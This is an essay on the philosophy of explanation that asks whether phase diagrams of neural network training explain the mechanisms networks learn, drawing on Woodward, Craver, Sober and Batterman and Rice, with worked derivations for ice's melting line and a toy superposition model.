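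Phase diagrams also avoid a standard problem for theories of explanation. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's examples, a falling barometer lets us predict a storm and a flagpole's shadow lets us calculate the pole's height, but neither explains the result. Woodward rules out such cases by requiring that answers to what-if questions hold under interventions, which change one variable in a way that can affect the outcome only through that variable. Moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't bring a storm, so the barometer fails this test. In a sweep, the experimenter sets the control parameter directly and trains a new network, so a reliable difference between the two sides of a boundary is an effect of that parameter.

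Chance limits what a phase diagram can explain near a boundary. When Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains, some developed an induction head early and others didn't. The number of chains can explain how likely a network was to develop one early, but not why a particular network did. Explaining the probability is enough for Woodward, who allows causes that only change probabilities.

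### When the what-if answers mislead

The argument is weaker when an axis is a proxy for another variable. The data fraction is one example, because the outcome seems to depend more directly on how many distinct pairs the training set contains. Raising the data fraction changes the outcome, so the data fraction passes Woodward's test. But the phase diagram is wrong if the experimenter keeps the number of examples the same and changes which ones are included.

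The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difference between two laws of falling bodies. Galileo's law, v = gt, gives the speed of a falling body after t seconds. Newton's law of gravitation also shows how that speed would change if the Earth were heavier or the body much further away, so it gives a deeper explanation. For the same reason, a map with distinct pairs on its axis would give a deeper explanation than one with the data fraction.

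Some axes are closer to indicators than causes. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in real training data. More views of a page wouldn't teach a model more about its topic if the training text stayed the same.

A different problem arises when one axis changes several things at once. Elhage and colleagues attribute superposition to the balance between the benefit of representing a feature and the interference it causes, which shifts as features become sparser. But sparser features also take longer to learn, so varying sparsity through p does not isolate the effect of interference.

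Bal's short training runs show that a correct what-if answer can come with a wrong explanation. The networks had room for all the features, and rare ones shared dimensions only because training had stopped too early. It was correct that fewer would have shared dimensions if they had been more common, but the added loss from interference wasn't the reason.

Varying width or weight decay also changes more than one thing at once. A wider network can store more and may learn faster, and weight decay affects both the weight norm and the speed of training. Experiments that isolate one of these effects are more informative. Truong and colleagues came closer to this by holding the norm fixed, and Gibson and colleagues did so by slowing a single circuit.

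It also matters how far the pattern holds. Hooke's law says that a spring's force is proportional to how far it is stretched, but this holds only until the spring deforms permanently or breaks. Woodward calls a generalization invariant under the interventions under which it still holds. A threshold at a particular weight decay is invariant only over a narrow range, because it moves when the training budget changes. The condition that ηλT must exceed a constant, where T is the training budget, holds over a wider range because it predicts where the threshold will move.

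In Woodward's account, applying to more systems doesn't make an explanation deeper. Liu and colleagues found the same kinds of region in phase diagrams for tables of permutations, modular addition and handwritten digits. This makes a shared cause more plausible, but it doesn't add to our understanding of what the outcome depends on in any one of these tasks.

### A map without parts

The opposing argument starts from a different idea of explanation:

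1. To explain a mechanism is to describe its parts, what they do and how they work together to produce the behaviour.
2. A phase diagram describes no parts.
3. So a phase diagram doesn't explain a mechanism.

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". In DNA replication, for example, the double helix unwinds and exposes its bases, matching bases bond to them, and after several more steps there are two helices. Describing these steps explains how the cell copies its DNA. Machamer and colleagues developed this account for molecular biology and neurobiology, and don't claim that every explanation describes a mechanism.

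Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, adds that a model can predict a behaviour well without explaining it. Snell's law gives the angle at which a beam of light bends when it passes from water into glass. It passes Woodward's test, because it predicts how the angle changes if we change the materials or the direction of the beam. The law is a good answer to why the beam bent by this angle and not another, but it only describes the bending and doesn't explain why light bends at all when it enters glass.

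A phase boundary in weight decay can explain why one network generalized within the training budget and another didn't, but it can't explain why weight decay has this effect or why the boundary exists.

Craver's main example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of nerve impulses. Their equations reproduced the shape, speed and threshold of the impulse, along with many other properties. One term contained the fourth power of a variable, and another contained the cube of a second variable multiplied by a third variable. These powers could be read as the probability that several particles in the cell membrane were all in position. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the fit was no evidence for such particles, because quite different equations would probably have worked as well. The explanation came later, when other researchers identified the protein channels that let charged atoms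 through the membrane.

A formula that fits a phase diagram often doesn't establish the mechanism behind it. Sarkar and Deka's formula with a critical width fitted their student models well, but so did a power law without one. Verma's exponent for the time to generalize doesn't come from any known process inside the networks.

Phase diagrams coloured by accuracy or loss don't describe a network's parts, but some others do. Elhage and colleagues coloured theirs by the lengths and overlaps of feature directions, and Gibson and colleagues used attention patterns. These diagrams show which parts a network has in each region, but not how the parts produce the output. Gibson and colleagues had to trace the circuits to learn that.

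Craver also argues that mechanists need such maps, because to explain a nerve impulse, one first has to know when it fails to occur and how changing conditions alter it. For example, the poison tetrodotoxin stops the impulse by blocking the sodium channels, which a correct account of the mechanism has to explain. Two proposed mechanisms may lead to the same predictions under normal conditions but different ones under unusual conditions. A phase diagram provides the same kind of information about training, so it can rule out proposed explanations even if it doesn't provide one itself.

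### How it works and why it arose

Defenders of phase diagrams can reply that the diagrams are meant to explain why a network has a mechanism, whereas the mechanist objection is about how the mechanism works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a similar distinction to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who separated constitutive explanations, which describe what something is made of, from etiological ones, which describe what caused it.

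If we set the weights of the two-feature network to W = [1, −1] by hand, it computes its outputs in exactly the same way as a network that learned those weights in training. But feature sparsity is part of the reason for the weights only in the trained network.

The reply is right about this, but it leaves three problems.

A mechanism also forms in steps. Machamer and colleagues want a description without gaps between the starting conditions and the result, but a phase diagram shows only the conditions and the result, not the training in between. A boundary at K = 94 could arise because two circuits form at different speeds or because two strategies have equal loss, and the original phase diagram would look the same in both cases.

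To explain a mechanism with a phase diagram, we also need to have identified the mechanism correctly. Zhong and colleagues' map appeared to show when networks learn the Clock and when they learn the Pizza. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that networks on both sides of the boundary form the same disc, the map must explain some other difference between them.

A phase boundary separates only the mechanisms that training produced, and doesn't explain why those were the candidates. For example, the pentagon and the hexagon are both critical points of a particular loss function, but finding this out required analyzing the function itself.

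Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, argue against treating the mechanistic theory of explanation and Woodward's as rivals. An account of how training builds a circuit would satisfy both, because it would describe parts and steps and also predict what happens when someone changes one of them.

### The melting line of ice

Some phase boundaries explain more than others. We can measure the temperature at which ice melts at different pressures and draw a line through the results, but we can also derive the slope of that line from other properties of ice and water.

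On the melting line, ice and water have the same free energy, the quantity that determines which is favoured at a given temperature and pressure. To stay on the line, we have to change temperature and pressure together so that the two free energies stay equal.

Warming favours water. Per kilogram and kelvin, it lowers water's free energy more than that of ice by the latent heat of melting divided by the temperature:

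334,000/273 ≈ 1,223 joules.

Pressure also favours water, because a kilogram of ice takes up about 0.0000907 cubic metres more space than a kilogram of water. Each additional megapascal therefore favours water by about 91 joules. If we warm the ice by one kelvin, we have to lower the pressure by 1,223/90.7 ≈ 13.5 megapascals to restore the balance, so the slope is about −13.5 megapascals per kelvin.

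The derivation explains more than the measured line does. We can measure the latent heat and the two volumes at ordinary pressure, without mapping the line. The derivation also shows what would change the line. If a substance expands when it melts, its line should slant the other way, as the lines of most substances do.

The derivation gives the slope of the melting line but not its position, so we still need one measured melting point. The slope also changes along the line, because the latent heat and the volumes change. If it stayed the same, ice under 210 megapascals would melt at about −16 °C, but it actually melts at about −22 °C. The derivation compares only two phases, and at higher pressures a denser form of ice takes over. It also doesn't explain why ordinary ice takes up more space than water, which depends on how the molecules are arranged.

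### The same calculation for superposition

The loss crossing in the two-feature model follows the same logic, with loss in place of free energy, and we can calculate its slope in the same way. If the features are binary, the model has no biases, and the second feature's importance I is below 1, then dropping that feature gives a loss of Ip, and the antipodal code gives a loss of (1 + I)p².

If I rises slightly, the cost of dropping the feature grows at a rate of p and that of the antipodal code at a rate of p². If p rises slightly, the rates are I and 2(1 + I)p, which equals 2I on the boundary. To stay on the boundary, both costs have to change by the same amount, so

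change in I / change in p = I/(p − p²).

At I = 0.1 and p = 1/11, the slope is 1.21, so if p rises by 0.01, the second feature's importance has to rise by about 0.012 for the two codes to remain equally good.

Each quantity in this slope describes how the network behaves. The rate p is the average error on the second feature when the network drops that feature, and p² is the average error when the feature shares the dimension. An experimenter could measure these errors in two trained networks, one of each kind, along with how each network's loss changes on slightly denser data. These measurements would give the slope of the boundary without any formula for the codes. If the trained boundary had a different slope, equal loss would probably not determine where the boundary lies.

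The loss crossing explains more than the melting line's slope does in one respect, because it also gives the boundary's position. But training can leave a network in one arrangement even when another has a lower loss, whereas water near its melting point usually changes phase fairly soon once another phase is favoured.

Most other boundaries in these maps are only partly derived, like those of Pracher and colleagues, or only measured, like Kataria's.

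A derivation can also start from the wrong mechanism. We can derive a boundary proportional to 1/λ by assuming either that the starting weights decay or that features grow. Craver would call each derivation a how-possibly model, a description of how a system could produce the behaviour. To explain a particular network, we have to show that the proposed process occurs in it.

### End states that don't depend on the path

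Some explanations don't need to trace the process. *Equilibrium explanation* (Sober, 1983) discusses cases in which many different histories lead to the same end state. The usual example is the biologist R. A. Fisher's argument about why many species have equal numbers of males and females. *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* sets out this argument step by step.

Suppose 200 females and 300 males have 600 children. Every child has one mother and one father, so the females have three children each on average and the males only two. Parents with an inherited tendency to have daughters therefore get more grandchildren, and this tendency spreads. Its advantage disappears as the numbers become more equal. The same argument works in reverse if females outnumber males. The population ends up with equal numbers whatever ratio it started with, and we don't need to know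 which births brought it there.

Sober considers equilibrium explanations non-causal, because they don't follow the actual sequence of events. On Woodward's account they can be causal, because we can ask what the end state depends on. For example, if raising a son took twice the resources of raising a daughter, the equilibrium sex ratio would be two daughters for every son. Potochnik, in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, also includes equilibrium explanations in a broadly causal account. For networks, it matters little whether we call the explanation causal, since the experimenter can change the loss function and see whether the end state changes.

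A minimum of the loss can explain a trained network in the same way. Ridge regression has only one minimum, and gradient descent reaches it wherever it starts if the steps are small enough. The final weights depend on the data and the weight decay, but not on the starting weights. Bal's control networks come close to this, because they all gave every feature its own dimension after enough training.

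The explanation fails when the outcome depends on the path of training. To explain why one of Neubauer and Assis's networks still has a square where the hexagon has a lower loss, we have to mention that it started from a square. Similarly, a single balance between two circuits can't explain why Varma and colleagues' networks needed less data when they had already learned to add.

An equilibrium explanation can also be correct for a process other than the one used to train the network. Chen and colleagues' formula for the change from pentagon to hexagon was about right for the Bayesian posterior, but not for gradient descent.

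An equilibrium explanation of a boundary needs evidence that training has only one likely end state on each side and that it reaches that state within the training budget. Gibson and colleagues' boundary at K = 94 meets neither condition. The circuit a network has depends on which one forms first, so an explanation has to describe the path training takes.

### Explaining by showing what doesn't matter

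Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, defend very simple models in another way. They argue that such a model explains real systems because we can show why the details that distinguish the systems are irrelevant to the behaviour they have in common, not because the model shares certain features with them.

Their approach draws on the physics of phase transitions. Magnets and fluids are very different materials, but they behave alike near their critical points. Physicists explain this with renormalization, a procedure that removes small-scale details step by step. It removes most differences between the materials but keeps properties such as symmetry and the number of spatial dimensions. A crude model with the right symmetry and number of dimensions can therefore give correct results for a real fluid.

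We can make a similar argument about the 1/λ boundary of grokking. Suppose that after the model fits the training data, everything that matters for generalization changes at a rate proportional to ηλ. Then the outcome after T steps depends on η and λ only through the product ηλT, so the boundary must lie at a fixed value of this product. This holds whether random weights decay or features grow, which is why linear models and networks with hidden layers can have boundaries of the same shape.

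But the argument covers so many systems only because it doesn't specify a mechanism. So it explains why different networks share a boundary, but not why any one of them has a particular circuit.

The details also have to be shown to be irrelevant, and similar curves alone don't show this. The constant in the 1/λ law was about ten times larger in Xu's transformers than in Pracher and colleagues', so the task, loss and optimizer together clearly affect the boundary's position, even if they may not affect its shape much. Guo, Liu and Gore provided better evidence of irrelevance by fixing feature directions at random, which left the trend of the loss unchanged. But the transition disappeared in that simplified network, so a detail can be irrelevant to the loss trend and still affect the boundary.

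In *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, Lange (2015) raises two main objections to Batterman and Rice. First, explanations normally run in one direction. We use a simple model to explain a fluid, but not the fluid to explain the model. If the explanation is only that both belong to a class whose members' differences don't matter, it should work equally well both ways. Second, the account risks becoming the kind it was supposed to replace, since belonging to such a class looks like a feature that the model and the fluid share.

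*Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2022) replies that these objections misunderstand what Batterman and Rice want to explain. On this reading, minimal models explain a pattern across many systems rather than a particular target system, so the question of whether the model explains the fluid or the fluid explains the model doesn't arise.

The reply may successfully defend Batterman and Rice's account, but it makes the account less useful for explaining mechanisms. Squared overlaps fall roughly as 1/m in both toy models and the final layers of language models. A proof that the differences between these networks don't affect this trend would explain why they share it. But to explain why a particular language model uses superposition, we would still have to find out what its training favoured and how its layers use the resulting representations.

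### Testing a proposed explanation

An explanation of a phase boundary should pass as many of the following tests as possible:

1. It predicts the boundary's position from quantities that don't depend on having seen the boundary. If the position comes from a fit, only the shape remains as a test.
2. It predicts in which direction, and preferably how far, the boundary moves when someone changes one proposed cause and leaves the others alone. The prediction should come before the experiment.
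3. It excludes rival explanations. The experiment should have a possible result that one account allows and the other rules out. For example, slowing a circuit without changing the loss of any strategy can separate a race from a loss crossing.
4. It refers to structure that someone has measured inside the trained networks, at a step where the rival mechanisms differ. At least some of these measurements should come from networks close to the boundary, where circuits are often harder to identify than they are deep inside a region.
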